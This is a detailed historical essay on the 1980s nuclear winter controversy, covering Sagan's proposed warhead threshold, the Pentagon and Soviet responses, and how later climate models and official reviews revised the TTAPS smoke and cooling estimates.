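*Reason* objected that paying for a campaign before publishing the study was very unusual, and compared it to an attempt to manipulate the stock market. The comparison is unfair, because *Science* had already accepted the paper when Sagan went to the press. But for the 54 days between the *Parade* article and the paper's publication, scientists who had not attended the review or obtained a draft could read the conclusion without being able to check the assumptions behind it.

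The authors cited prior review and urgency in their defence. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan pointed to the April meeting, "detailed scrutiny" of the results and half a dozen confirming calculations. He had also sent a draft of the article to people likely to disagree with him, including Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb and favoured a stronger nuclear arsenal. Sagan argued that if nuclear war was much worse than governments believed, they urgently needed to consider the implications.

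The review took place, but it did not settle the numbers. The Livermore scientists who read a draft in August still doubted the smoke estimates, which most of the confirming calculations had borrowed. Sagan also wrote that a National Academy of Sciences panel had reached similar conclusions. That panel did not publish until December 1984, and it took the TTAPS analysis as its starting point, according to the Department of Defense's *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985). Readers in 1983 therefore could not check the panel's support, which was not fully independent of TTAPS. Urgency was a good reason to announce the finding without waiting years for certainty, but a weaker reason to announce it eight weeks before the paper was published.

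### The argument in *Foreign Affairs*

Sagan opened his article by conceding that apocalyptic predictions "require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. He later wrote that when a matter is so serious and uncertain, it is wise to consider the worst case, especially if its probability is not extremely small. These principles are compatible because the first concerns what to believe and the second concerns what to guard against. Much of the dispute over his article comes from the difficulty of distinguishing them.

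Sagan estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If humanity lasted ten million years, as a successful species might, and the population stayed constant with people living for about 100 years, some 500 trillion people were yet to be born. Counting lives alone, extinction would therefore be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be as bad as the certain death of 500 million people. Anyone who accepts this comparison has reason to act on weak evidence. Many policymakers did not accept it, and Sagan acknowledged that some of them thought a higher death toll made little difference to policy. He addressed the rest of the article to them.

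Sagan's main proposal was to cut the world's arsenals below the level at which a nuclear winter could happen. He put this threshold at "very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads". The United States and the Soviet Union then had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands, and nearly 50,000 nuclear weapons in all. By his count, the United States had crossed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

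### Testing the threshold

Sagan's text and notes supply a climatic threshold and a way to estimate how many explosions would reach it, though he did not set out a full derivation. In a note, he put the threshold at about 100 Tg of smoke, released more or less at once. In the TTAPS attack on city centres, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each produced about 135 Tg, so a few hundred explosions over cities seemed enough. An attack on missile silos would need 2,000 to 3,000 large surface bursts, which would raise dust and start fires around the silos.

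Dividing 100 Tg by the smoke from each warhead shows how much the answer depends on which TTAPS figures one uses:

| Assumption about smoke | Smoke per warhead (Tg) | Warheads needed for 100 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mt attack on cities, as TTAPS modelled it | 0.135 | 740 |
| Baseline war, average over all targets | 0.022 | 4,600 |
| The same city attack, with the baseline war's smoke per megaton on cities | 0.015 | 6,700 |

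Only the figure of 740 falls within Sagan's range. It depends on the high values for fuel and smoke that TTAPS chose for the city attack. With their baseline values, the threshold is nine times higher. Even this spread leaves out most of the uncertainty about fires that Levi and Rothman described.

The 100 Tg threshold is also doubtful. Sagan wrote that smoke would have only minor effects below it and rapidly worsening ones above it, but sunlight declines steadily from the first tonne of smoke. If smoke spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere and each gram removes the light falling on 5 square metres, 25 Tg blocks 39% of direct overhead sunlight and 50 Tg blocks 62%. Temperature might change more abruptly, but a model of a single column of air was poor evidence of how much smoke would cause that change.

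The threshold also depends on the warheads' targets, not just on the arsenal. Five hundred warheads on cities could affect the climate more than several thousand on silos in open country.

Sagan knew most of this. He called the threshold crude, warned that its boundaries were more uncertain than his graph showed, and said it applied only to arsenals with roughly the existing mix of yields. He wanted a number because a small enough arsenal would rule out the catastrophe whatever computers, commanders or political leaders did. An extreme case suits that purpose, just as an engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest plausible load. But a safety limit is different from an estimate of where disaster begins, and Sagan blurred the two in his summary, where he wrote that "a threshold exists" and gave a range of 500 to 2,000 warheads.

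### Deep cuts, and the alternatives Sagan rejected

Sagan called for cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90%. A 90% cut would reduce 18,000 strategic warheads to 1,800, just below the top of his range, and reaching 500 would take a 97% cut. He compared two proposals then under discussion in the United States. "Build-down", under which each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones, would not bring the superpowers below the threshold until about 2020. "Deep cuts", which would start by halving the arsenals, could do so by 2000. He thought a thousand warheads would still deter an attack, since governments in the 1950s and 1960s had considered arsenals of about that size sufficient.

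He also argued that nuclear winter changed the logic of a first strike. Destroying the other side's silos, bomber bases and command posts would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, which was near or above the threshold. The attacker might then freeze even if the victim never fired back, and Sagan called such an attack "tantamount to national suicide". That claim goes further than his central estimates. The TTAPS case closest to such an attack had 2,250 explosions on military targets and no fires. Its cooling was of the order of 10 °C, enough to ruin harvests but much milder than in the baseline war. The argument is stronger if the victim retaliates. If a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal survived, the victim could aim 500 warheads at cities.

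Sagan considered other ways out and found fault with each:

- A treaty against targeting cities would be impossible to verify, because crews could change a missile's target an hour after the inspectors left.
- Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding would start few fires. They would also be ideal for a surprise attack on silos, so deploying them would frighten the other side.
- Shelters that could sustain people through months of cold were too expensive for most families, and would do nothing for countries outside the war.

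He also foresaw that governments might try to exploit the threshold. A country could move its missiles into cities or forests so that any attack on them would set off a nuclear winter, or a minor nuclear power could expand its arsenal to 500 warheads to be taken seriously. He expected other countries to notice such moves and oppose them.

### Congress asks the Pentagon for an answer

Congress had taken up the subject before TTAPS finished their work. Scouras and colleagues list a hearing in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks's paper. They also list testimony by Sagan, other nuclear winter scientists and their critics in May, June and September 1984 and March 1985. Two House subcommittees concerned with the environment held the joint hearing of 14 March 1985. According to Smithsonian magazine, Sagan and Teller both testified and both stressed extreme cases, Sagan for the climate and Teller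 for the Soviet threat.

Congress also required the Secretary of Defense to report by 1 March 1985 on the science, its implications for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence, and how the department would change its policies as a result. Military officials had been studying the problem for some time. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has shown that a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing in February 1984 included a chart of the "atmospheric trauma" that smoke would cause.

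In the report that Secretary Caspar Weinberger sent to Congress, the Department of Defense agreed that enough smoke at a sufficient height would cool the ground, but had "very little confidence" that anyone could soon predict by how much, for how long or after what level of attack. By doubting that the level of attack could be predicted, the department contradicted Sagan's threshold without mentioning it. It quoted an advisory panel that considered the evidence equally compatible with months of freezing temperatures and with no long-term effect.

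Its best technical example concerned fires outside cities. Two researchers, Small and Bush, had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets one by one, using the local weather, vegetation and likely spread of fire. They found less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of over 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This seriously challenged the figures for forests, but the study did not cover cities, which produced most of the smoke in the baseline war.

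The department concluded that deterrence, arms control and missile defence all "remain fundamentally sound". It noted that the United States did not target civilian populations and had reduced the total yield of its stockpile nearly fourfold in about 20 years. But Sagan had already observed that factories, refineries, railways and command centres are mostly in or near cities, and a burning refinery gives off the same smoke whether or not the attacker was targeting civilians. A lower total yield does not necessarily mean less smoke either, because several small warheads can burn as much of a city as one large one.

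Both the department and Sagan thought the modest arms cuts then under negotiation would do little about nuclear winter. The administration had proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, a cut of about a third, which would have left 10,000 between them. Sagan and the department also acknowledged that the estimates were highly uncertain. Because of that uncertainty, Sagan wanted to reduce the arsenals at once, while the department wanted to wait for research, on which it planned to spend $2.5 million in 1986.

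Congress was not satisfied and asked for a new report in 1986. It also passed a law requiring the United States to pursue joint studies with the Soviet Union, as Scouras and colleagues record. In March 1986 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, called nuclear winter "a plausible theory with numerous uncertainties" in *Nuclear Winter: Uncertainties Surround the Long-Term Effects of Nuclear War*.

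### An argument for and against the missile shield

President Reagan had proposed a defence against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (nicknamed "Star Wars"), in March 1983, seven months before the *Parade* article. He took nuclear winter seriously enough to bring it up himself in an interview on 11 February 1985, which Retro Report quotes. He cited scientists who said that a nuclear war would have no winner because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it".

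*Smithsonian* magazine argued that nuclear winter doomed the missile shield from the start. The administration drew the opposite conclusion. The Department of Defense argued that even a single layer of defence, by destroying warheads before they could start fires, might protect the climate better than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. *Reason* magazine made a similar case and added that fear of nuclear winter justified building newer weapons and more shelters.

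Sagan replied that too many warheads would get through. He cited optimistic estimates that 5 to 30% of attacking missiles would reach their targets, but he thought most competent estimates ran from 50 to 99%. If both sides fired all 18,000 strategic warheads, even the optimistic range would mean 900 to 5,400 explosions. Sagan put the threshold for a nuclear winter at 500 to 2,000, so most of that range would still cause one. If the true threshold were 6,700, the same shield would prevent it. The dispute over missile defence therefore depended partly on the threshold, which Sagan had estimated and the Pentagon considered unknowable. Sagan also expected the other side to respond by building more missiles or setting its warheads to explode when intercepted, possibly over cities or forests.

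A study that the Defense Nuclear Agency commissioned from Palomar Corporation, a consulting firm, was less confident than the official report. The 73-page study became public under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Los Angeles Times described it in September 1985 in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Palomar agreed that intercepting warheads could make a nuclear winter less likely, but warned that a country under attack might still retaliate massively and that smoke high in the air could blind the shield's sensors. It also found that American planners did not consider how much smoke a given target would produce.

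The study also concluded that fear of nuclear winter might make a first strike less tempting, as Sagan hoped, but could make a small attack on the enemy's leaders more attractive than a large one on its missiles. American threats to use a few nuclear weapons might lose credibility if even limited use could endanger the United States. Moving city dwellers to the countryside, a central part of civil defence plans, would not necessarily help them survive months of cold, it added. The agency stressed that the study was not official policy.

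### How the Soviet government used the idea

Soviet scientists had joined the Washington conference by television link from Moscow. Sagan asked them for measurements of particles from Soviet nuclear tests and of smoke from large fires, and for their views on how a war might be fought. According to Goure, they never supplied either. Turco complained in September 1984 that the Soviet side had provided "no substantial physical data" in eight months.

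Soviet officials and their scientific spokesmen were quicker to see the finding's political uses. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's group modelled the 100 Mt attack on cities using TTAPS's assumptions about smoke, and spokesmen cited the result as proof that the "limited" nuclear war they accused Washington of planning would destroy everyone. They also used the idea against missile defence. In February 1986, Moscow Radio argued in an English-language broadcast that some warheads would inevitably get through the shield, that 100 to 150 Mt on the largest cities would bring three months of nuclear winter, and that this would end life on Earth, which was more than TTAPS had ever claimed.

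Goure found that Soviet state media gave foreign audiences far more detail about nuclear winter than they gave the Soviet public, and he quoted a Soviet worry that too much talk of this kind could "morally disarm our people". He found no sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet military strategy or civil defence, and the published literature on both ignored it. This does not prove that Soviet leaders disbelieved it, because Goure used only open sources, which would not have shown a secret change of strategy. In December 1984, American intelligence analysts wrote that the leaders' private views were "not known" (*The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, a declassified assessment available from The Black Vault).

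### Did nuclear winter help to end the arms race?

Those who believe that nuclear winter influenced arms policy rely mainly on statements attributed to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. According to Smithsonian magazine, he told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. Robock and colleagues put the claim in the title of their 2023 review, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*.

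Scouras and colleagues disagree, having found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. They call it "particularly speculative" to treat nuclear winter as a major factor in ending the Cold War, and note that leaders on all sides used the idea to support what they already believed.

Gorbachev's word is good evidence that nuclear winter worried him, but it does not show that he would have acted differently without that worry. The treaty he and Reagan signed in December 1987 abolished a class of missiles with shorter ranges than intercontinental ones. In 1981, before anyone had calculated a nuclear winter, the Reagan administration had proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles in this class. Fear of nuclear winter therefore did not produce the proposal, though it may have made Gorbachev more willing to accept such terms.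 Later cuts were much larger, but neither superpower adopted Sagan's threshold as a target, and by 2017 the world still had about a quarter as many nuclear weapons as in the 1980s.

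## How did better models and official reviews revise the estimates?

Between 1984 and 1989, several groups repeated the calculation with models that had oceans, winds, seasons and rain. Most of their corrections made the first weeks after a war less cold, but some made the cold last much longer. Muench, Banta and colleagues reviewed this work for the US Air Force in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (1988). They concluded that a given amount of smoke would cool the ground less than the early studies had found. They had also become more certain that a large war would make life harder for a long time for survivors far from the fighting.

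The corrections below concern the effects of a smoke cloud about the size TTAPS assumed. The size of the cloud was a separate dispute.

### Ocean heat

TTAPS had made a rough allowance for the oceans, but their column model could not calculate how ocean heat would reach the land. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), Covey, Schneider and Thompson used the three-dimensional model of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). They placed an even band of smoke around the globe between 30 and 60 degrees north, from 1 to 11 kilometres up, and held it there for up to 20 days. The smoke had an absorption optical depth of 3, so it absorbed 95% of sunlight from directly overhead.

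In July, land under the band was about 25 °C colder than normal between days 10 and 15. The TTAPS column had cooled by 30 to 35 °C, and a column model that Crutzen and two colleagues ran in 1984 cooled by about 40 °C. Sea air accounts for much of the difference, because it blew far inland above the surface and turbulence mixed its warmth downwards. Western Europe and the western United States cooled much less than the interiors of North America and Asia, most of which fell below freezing within ten days.

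The warmth that reaches the ground in a model depends on how the model treats turbulence. Robert Cess of the State University of New York and his colleagues ran another three-dimensional model with the same simplifications as NCAR's, and its land cooled by about 7 °C more than NCAR's did. Muench and colleagues attribute most of the difference to weaker downward mixing of heat. The direction of the ocean correction was therefore clear, but its size was uncertain by several degrees.

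The NCAR model also kept the sea surface at its usual temperature. This hardly matters over three weeks, but over a year the model would understate the cooling, because a real ocean would gradually lose heat and warm the land less.

### Winds and patchy smoke

In 1985 Starley Thompson of NCAR let the model's winds carry the smoke. He simulated the release of 180 Tg of smoke over the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries during two days in July. Ten days later, smoke covered almost everything north of 10°N, though it was at least ten times as dense in some places as in others. Land between 30°N and 60°N cooled by 23 °C on average, only 2 °C less than when the smoke was held in a fixed band.

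The two runs used different amounts of smoke (the fixed band held about 140 Tg, if each gram absorbs the light falling on 2 square metres), so the 2 °C is only a rough measure of the effect of patchiness. But in *Climatic response to large atmospheric smoke injections*, Ghan, MacCracken and Walton (1988) found an effect in the same direction. The land cooled more when they released smoke gradually, which spread it more evenly, than when they released it suddenly. MacCracken correctly warned in 1983 that an even layer exaggerates the average cooling, but the exaggeration was small once thick smoke had spread for a week or two.

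### Season

Season made the largest difference. Under the same fixed band of smoke, land in the NCAR model cooled by 25 °C in July, 18 °C in April and only 4 °C in January, when those latitudes get little sunlight for smoke to block. TTAPS had missed this seasonal difference because their model used annual average sunlight.

Covey and colleagues wrote that continental interiors could fall well below freezing within days "regardless of season". That claim is weak for January, when many of those interiors are already below freezing. According to the *Executive Summary* of SCOPE's international study, which includes *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, the first weeks after a winter war might be hard to distinguish in many areas from an ordinary severe winter. But the cold would cover much of the hemisphere at once, and frost could reach regions that rarely or never have it.

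The climate effects of a spring war would not be much milder than those of a summer one. Ghan and colleagues found that, several weeks after the fires, smoke released in April cooled northern land about as much as smoke released in July.

### Rain

Rain removes some smoke from the plume over the fire, more as the smoke passes through weather over the next few days, and more from the merged cloud over the following weeks. Most studies estimated the early losses at 30–50%, but nobody had measured them over a burning city.

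William Cotton of Colorado State University simulated the storm cloud above a city fire, and Robert Banta, one of the Air Force reviewers, ran a version of the same model. In both simulations, rain removed 2% of the smoke or less. Strong updraughts carried the droplets to freezing heights before much rain could form, and when the cloud evaporated at the top, it released the smoke it had captured. When a colleague of Cotton's assumed that the particles took up water readily, rain still removed only about 20%. If rain removed 2% and nothing else removed smoke in the first days, the usual assumption that 50% was removed would have understated the surviving smoke by nearly half.

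Other weather would probably remove some of the smoke. In 1986 a team at the British Meteorological Office simulated a patch of smoke 150 kilometres across on a fair June day. Within twelve hours the sun had heated the smoke, and the rising air had formed clouds that did not appear in a run without smoke. The model did not calculate whether these clouds would wash the smoke out. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed this work on mid-sized weather systems and accused other researchers of failing to quantify their large uncertainties. Muench and colleagues kept the 50% figure but called it crude, and now used it to cover all smoke removal before the plumes merged. So nobody could say whether the early estimates had allowed for too much rain or too little.

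The effect of rain on the merged cloud is easier to estimate. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory added the removal of smoke by rain to the NCAR model. In their July simulations, land cooled by 10 °C with 60 Tg of smoke and 20 °C with 170 Tg. Thompson's runs, which had no rain removal, gave 14 °C and 23 °C for almost the same amounts. Part of that difference may come from the averaging, since the Los Alamos averages start from day 0, when the land had not yet cooled, and Thompson's start from day 10.

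### Self-lofting

The same Los Alamos work provided the strongest reason to think that TTAPS had underestimated the danger. *Influence of solar heating and precipitation scavenging on the simulated lifetime* (Malone et al., 1985) modelled smoke as sunlight heated it, winds moved it and rain removed it. The heated smoke rose well above its starting height, and the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere, re-formed beneath it, keeping it above the rain. In the July simulation, the air 15 kilometres above the Arctic warmed by about 100 °C.

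Each run lasted 40 days. Muench and colleagues reproduce the amounts left at the end, from the fuller version that Malone and colleagues published in 1986. The last column gives the time the remaining smoke would need to fall to 37% of its amount on day 40, if rain and settling went on removing it at the same rate:

| Season | Starting height (km) | Smoke released (Tg) | Left after 40 days | Further lifetime (days) |
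|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0–9 | 5 | 7% | 17 |
| July | 0–9 | 20 | 22% | 40 |
| July | 0–9 | 60 | 35% | 105 |
| July | 0–9 | 170 | 36% | 180 |
| July | 0–9 | 500 | 28% | 217 |
| July | 2–5 | 170 | 32% | 150 |
| January | 0–9 | 170 | 14% | 45 |
| January | 2–5 | 170 | 4% | 14 |

TTAPS had assumed that rain would clear the troposphere within weeks. In the July run with 170 Tg of smoke, about 60 Tg was still in the air after 40 days, and much of it would have remained for half a year. The smoke lasted because it absorbed enough sunlight to rise above the rain, though a 5 Tg cloud absorbed too little to do so.

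The table is also relevant to a dispute about how high smoke plumes rise. Cotton's fire sent 44% of its smoke into the stratosphere, but he had assumed very dense fuel and the unstable air of a June day in Denver. A fire with a tenth of the heat left most of its smoke in the lower troposphere, and Muench and colleagues thought this weaker fire more typical of a modern city. The smoke's starting height would matter a great deal in January, when smoke that started low was mostly gone after 40 days, but little in July, because sunlight lifted the low smoke.

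Lofting prolonged the cold much more than it deepened it. Ghan and colleagues, using a different model, found that lofting made the smoke last about ten times as long as particles normally do.

### Infrared effects of smoke

Smoke absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off and sends part of it back down. TTAPS included this effect in their column model, but the first three-dimensional models treated smoke as perfectly transparent to infrared. The correction therefore applies to the results of 1984 and 1985, not to the original paper.

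Thompson, Ramaswamy and Covey (1987), in *Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War Aerosols in General Circulation Model Simulations*, ran the NCAR model with and without the smoke's infrared effect, simulating the release of 60 or 180 Tg of smoke in July. With smoke that was transparent to infrared, land in the middle latitudes cooled by 15 to 20 °C. Adding the infrared effect reduced this cooling by 4 to 6 °C, or very roughly 30%. This was one of several changes behind the milder results that Thompson and Stephen Schneider had already published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. Making the smoke more or less black, by changing its soot content within a plausible range, also changed the temperature by 4 to 6 °C.

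S. Fred Singer, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had centred his 1984 criticism on infrared heat. He argued that nobody could be sure whether the ground would cool or warm without counting every flow of energy. Later models showed that he had identified a real omission in the three-dimensional work, but including it came nowhere near reversing the cooling. He also suggested that smouldering fires would warm the surface. Covey, Schneider and Thompson calculated that this heat would average about 1 watt per square metre over northern land, while the smoke would remove 200 to 300 watts of sunlight per square metre.

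Other simplifications pulled in both directions:

- **Dust.** The three-dimensional runs of 1984 and 1985 left it out. In a column model that two NCAR scientists ran in 1985, dust deepened the cooling from 32 to 40 °C, though they assumed three times as much dust as the National Research Council did.
- **Constant sun.** To save computing time, the models spread each day's sunlight evenly over the daylight hours. Cess found that thick smoke then let through 41 watts per square metre instead of 55, out of a normal 250, so the models cooled the ground too much.
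- **Scattering.** The same models ignored sunlight that smoke scatters back to space. By Cess's estimate, this cancelled about half of the error from the constant sun.
- **Still air near the ground.** When Ghan and colleagues allowed for the weak mixing of cold air under warm air, the surface cooling in the first few weeks grew by about 30%.

### Snow and sea ice

Snow and sea ice build up on a cold surface, reflect sunlight and keep the surface cold after the smoke has thinned. Alan Robock examined this effect in 1984 with an energy-balance model, which tracks the heat that each band of latitude gains and loses. His model included the upper layer of the ocean. He assumed that the smoke would disappear as quickly as TTAPS had said, but the cooling in his model still lasted for years. Later three-dimensional models with an ocean that could cool gave the same result.

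Crutzen and his colleagues estimated the size of a similar effect over land. In their column model, the temperature had recovered by 90% after about 45 days. When they assumed that frozen ground reflected half the sunlight, as dirty snow does, instead of the usual 12%, recovery took about 90 days.

Soot that falls on snow works against this feedback. Warren and Wiscombe (1985), in *Dirty snow after nuclear war*, pointed out that soot would darken snow and sea ice, which would absorb more sunlight. Vogelmann, Robock and Ellingson (1988), in *Effects of dirty snow in nuclear winter simulations*, calculated that the soot could reduce the reflectivity of these surfaces by up to half. They found that this would have little effect on temperature in the middle and low latitudes, but possibly a large one near the poles.

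### Thin smoke and the loss of rain

Because lofted smoke could last so long, some researchers shifted their attention from the first weeks after a war to the months that followed. In *General circulation model simulation of mild nuclear winter effects*, Pittock, Walsh and Frederiksen (1989) modelled a uniform global smoke layer with an absorption optical depth of 0.2, which removes 18% of overhead sunlight. They estimated that 50 to 150 Tg of smoke from a war in the northern spring or summer could leave a layer of about that optical depth in the stratosphere up to a year later. They ran the model for 105 days in constant January and constant July conditions.

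The ground cooled by several degrees, and rainfall in the tropics and monsoon regions fell by about half. Rain from mid-latitude storms hardly changed. In a few places the soil dried out so completely that evaporation stopped cooling it, and the ground became slightly warmer.

Ghan and colleagues also found that smoke could greatly reduce rainfall over land while causing only modest cooling. The smoke warmed the air above and cooled the air below, which weakened the mixing that carries moisture up from the ground. In a simulation with 150 Tg of smoke, described in *Climatic response to large summertime injections of smoke into the atmosphere*, the tropical circulation that feeds the rain belts doubled in strength for about a week and then became weaker than normal. Temperatures alone would not show this damage, which would fall largely on countries outside the war.

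### Comparing the results

Many apparent disagreements between the studies arise because they report different quantities. TTAPS's −15 to −25 °C are actual temperatures, while most later figures are drops below normal. Column models give the largest drop reached on a planet without oceans, whereas the NCAR and Los Alamos figures are averages over one or two weeks for all land in a band of latitude, including coasts. These averages also depend on the band chosen. In one Los Alamos run, land cooled by 20 °C between 30 and 60 degrees north but by only 8 °C between the equator and 30 degrees north.

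| Study | Type of model | Smoke | Length of run | Cooling and what it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS (1983), baseline | Single column | 225 Tg, plus dust | About a year | 30–35 °C, largest fall, no ocean |
| Covey and colleagues (1984) | Three-dimensional, fixed smoke | Absorption optical depth 3 at 30–60° N | 20 days | 25 °C in July, 18 °C in April, 4 °C in January; land average, days 10–15 |
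| Robock (1984) | Energy balance with upper ocean | Band at 30–70° N, short-lived | Several years | Cooling persists for years |
| Thompson (1985) | Three-dimensional, moving smoke, no rain removal | 60, 180 and 540 Tg | About 20 days | 14, 23 and 26 °C; July land average at 30–60° N, days 10–15 |
| Malone and colleagues (1985–86) | Three-dimensional, moving smoke with rain removal | 60, 170 and 500 Tg | 40 days | 10, 20 and 30 °C; July land average at 30–60° N, days 0–14 |
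| Thompson and colleagues (1987) | The same type, with infrared effects | 60 and 180 Tg | A few weeks | 4–6 °C less than the 15–20 °C without infrared; July land average, middle latitudes |
| Ghan and colleagues (1988) | Three-dimensional, troposphere only | Many amounts | Several weeks or more | Proportional to smoke for small amounts; larger amounts only prolong it |
| Pittock and colleagues (1989) | Three-dimensional, fixed smoke | Absorption optical depth 0.2 worldwide | 105 days | Several degrees; daily average at the soil surface |

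Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, argued that the new temperature falls were very similar to those of 1983 when properly compared. As one of the TTAPS authors he had an interest in the answer, but the summer figures support him. TTAPS's own allowance for the ocean reduces a fall of 35 °C to about 25 °C in the interior and 10 °C near the coast. The newer average fall of 20 to 23 °C over all mid-latitude land in July is at least as severe, and it came from less smoke. The claim does not hold for January, and it became harder to defend once the three-dimensional models included infrared effects.

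### The dispute over the amount of smoke

In Thompson's three runs, tripling the smoke from 60 to 180 Tg added 9 °C of cooling, but tripling it again added only 3 °C. This suggests that an error in the smoke estimate would affect the predicted cooling much more below about 180 Tg, where the new estimates were heading, than above it.

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, had set the smoke estimate that most modellers used. Its committee assumed that 1,500 Mt would explode over cities. A third of the burned area would overlap, so the committee counted only 1,000 Mt, with each megaton burning 250 square kilometres. At 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the total area of 250,000 square kilometres held 10,000 Tg of fuel. Three quarters of the fuel would burn, 4% of the burned fuel would become smoke, and rain would remove half the smoke, leaving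 150 Tg. Smoke from forests brought the total to 180 Tg.

Crutzen and his colleagues Ian Galbally and Christoph Brühl instead started from production statistics and estimated how much wood, paper, oil and plastic the developed countries contained. Muench and colleagues made a third estimate from a 1986 inventory by Bing, a Livermore scientist. For comparison, they spread the smoke from cities over half of the Northern Hemisphere in each case:

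| | National Research Council | Crutzen, Galbally and Brühl | Muench and colleagues, middle values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban fuel burned (Tg) | 7,500 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Smoke before rain (Tg) | 300 | 80 | 63 |
| Share removed early by rain | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Optical depth after rain | Over 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Direct overhead beam that gets through | Under 0.3% | 2% | 14% |

Crutzen's group estimated little more than a quarter as much smoke as the Council but about two thirds of the optical depth, because they assumed that rain would remove less of the smoke and that each gram would block more light. They put the extinction at 6.8 square metres per gram for smoke from wood and 10.5 for smoke from oil, against the Council's 5.5 for all smoke.

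Bing's inventory is the strongest evidence against the Council's figure. He counted 7,700 Tg of fuel in all the cities of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, while the committee assumed that 7,500 Tg would burn in half of their area. If half of Bing's fuel burned and the committee's other assumptions were unchanged, about 58 Tg of urban smoke would remain after rain, instead of 150 Tg. Surveys of real cities also found less fuel than the committee assumed. Data from the late 1960s showed 14 kilograms per square metre in the built-up parts of Detroit and 7 in San Jose, compared with the committee's 40.

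Oil was the other large unknown. Refineries and tank farms held only 6% of the fuel in Bing's inventory, but in the Air Force reviewers' middle case they produced 40% of the urban smoke. A war would produce that smoke only if someone targeted the refineries. When the reviewers used low values throughout and assumed no attack on these stocks, their estimate of optical depth fell from 2 to 0.2, which would let through 82% of direct sunlight. With high values, it rose to 10, which would mean almost complete darkness.

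In *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (*Nature*, 1986), Joyce Penner of Livermore reviewed the published estimates and concluded that they were consistent with anything from comparatively minor to massive effects on the climate. Pittock and colleagues give her range for smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere as an absorption optical depth of 0.2 to 4.2 without the main oil stocks, and 0.4 to 6.1 with them. They thought the lower figures were too low. Penner had assumed that particles would absorb less light as they stuck together, but soot tends to form loose chains that absorb almost as well as separate particles. On that view, the minimum would be 0.4 without the oil stocks and 1.0 with them.

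By 1988 Turco and the Soviet scientist Georgy Golitsyn had revised the estimated smoke from a major war to between 27 and 290 Tg. They had also revised the light-absorbing area of each gram to between 5 and 9 square metres, compared with the Council's 2. The effects of less smoke and greater absorption per gram roughly cancelled out, so the estimated darkness changed little from 1985.

Estimates of forest smoke also fell, though researchers disagreed about how much. According to Turco, critics questioned some of the assumptions in Small and Bush's survey of targets outside cities, and a later analysis in the SCOPE study raised the survey's fuel estimate about tenfold. Both sides agreed that city smoke mattered more.

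Better measurements might have narrowed these ranges, but few people were making them. SCOPE noted that nobody had quantitative information on the smoke from the fires at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the summer of 1985 Peter Hobbs, of the University of Washington, sought money to fly instruments through the smoke of large forest fires in the western United States. The Defense Nuclear Agency turned him down, calling it an opportunity but not a good one. No research aircraft was available on 3 August, when Canadian foresters burned 6.4 square kilometres of felled timber at Chapleau, Ontario. Turco watched from the ground. The smoke rose to about 6 kilometres under a cap of cloud, and he saw no rain, but he could not tell how the cloud had changed the particles.

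### The official reviews

George Carrier of Harvard chaired the National Research Council's 18-member committee, and 29 other scientists contributed. The committee published its report in December 1984, before any three-dimensional model could simulate smoke heating the air and being carried by the winds that this heating changed. Its central estimate was the 180 Tg of smoke already described, which gives an optical depth of about 4 over the whole hemisphere. Its fuel estimate proved to be the weakest part of its work. The committee stressed that the height of the smoke depends on the fire's heat and size, the wind, and the temperature and moisture of the surrounding air. According to Turco's summary, the committee, SCOPE and a Canadian review all found a "clear possibility" of nuclear winter, with significant uncertainties still to resolve.

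The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body of the International Council of Scientific Unions, considered a war of about 6,000 Mt and deliberately avoided both the mildest and the worst cases. It expected 50 to 150 Tg of smoke, including about 30 Tg of soot, to remain in the air after the early rain. If that soot came from cities and spread over the northern middle latitudes, it would cut sunlight at the ground by at least 90%.

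For a war between spring and early autumn, SCOPE estimated that temperatures would fall by 20 to 40 °C within a few days on continental land under dense patches of smoke. The average effect would be milder, with summer temperatures in the middle latitudes dropping to those of autumn or early winter for weeks or more. Over the following months or years, the whole globe might cool by several degrees, and the Asian and African monsoons might weaken. The reviewers named early removal by rain, the clumping of particles, mid-sized weather systems and the long-term fate of the smoke as major unknowns. But they thought uncertainties in the climate models probably did not affect the general character of the result.

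SCOPE's support was not independent of the scientists who had proposed the idea. The six scientists who wrote its first volume included Turco and Ackerman from TTAPS, as well as Crutzen and MacCracken. But they lowered their own earlier estimates of smoke.

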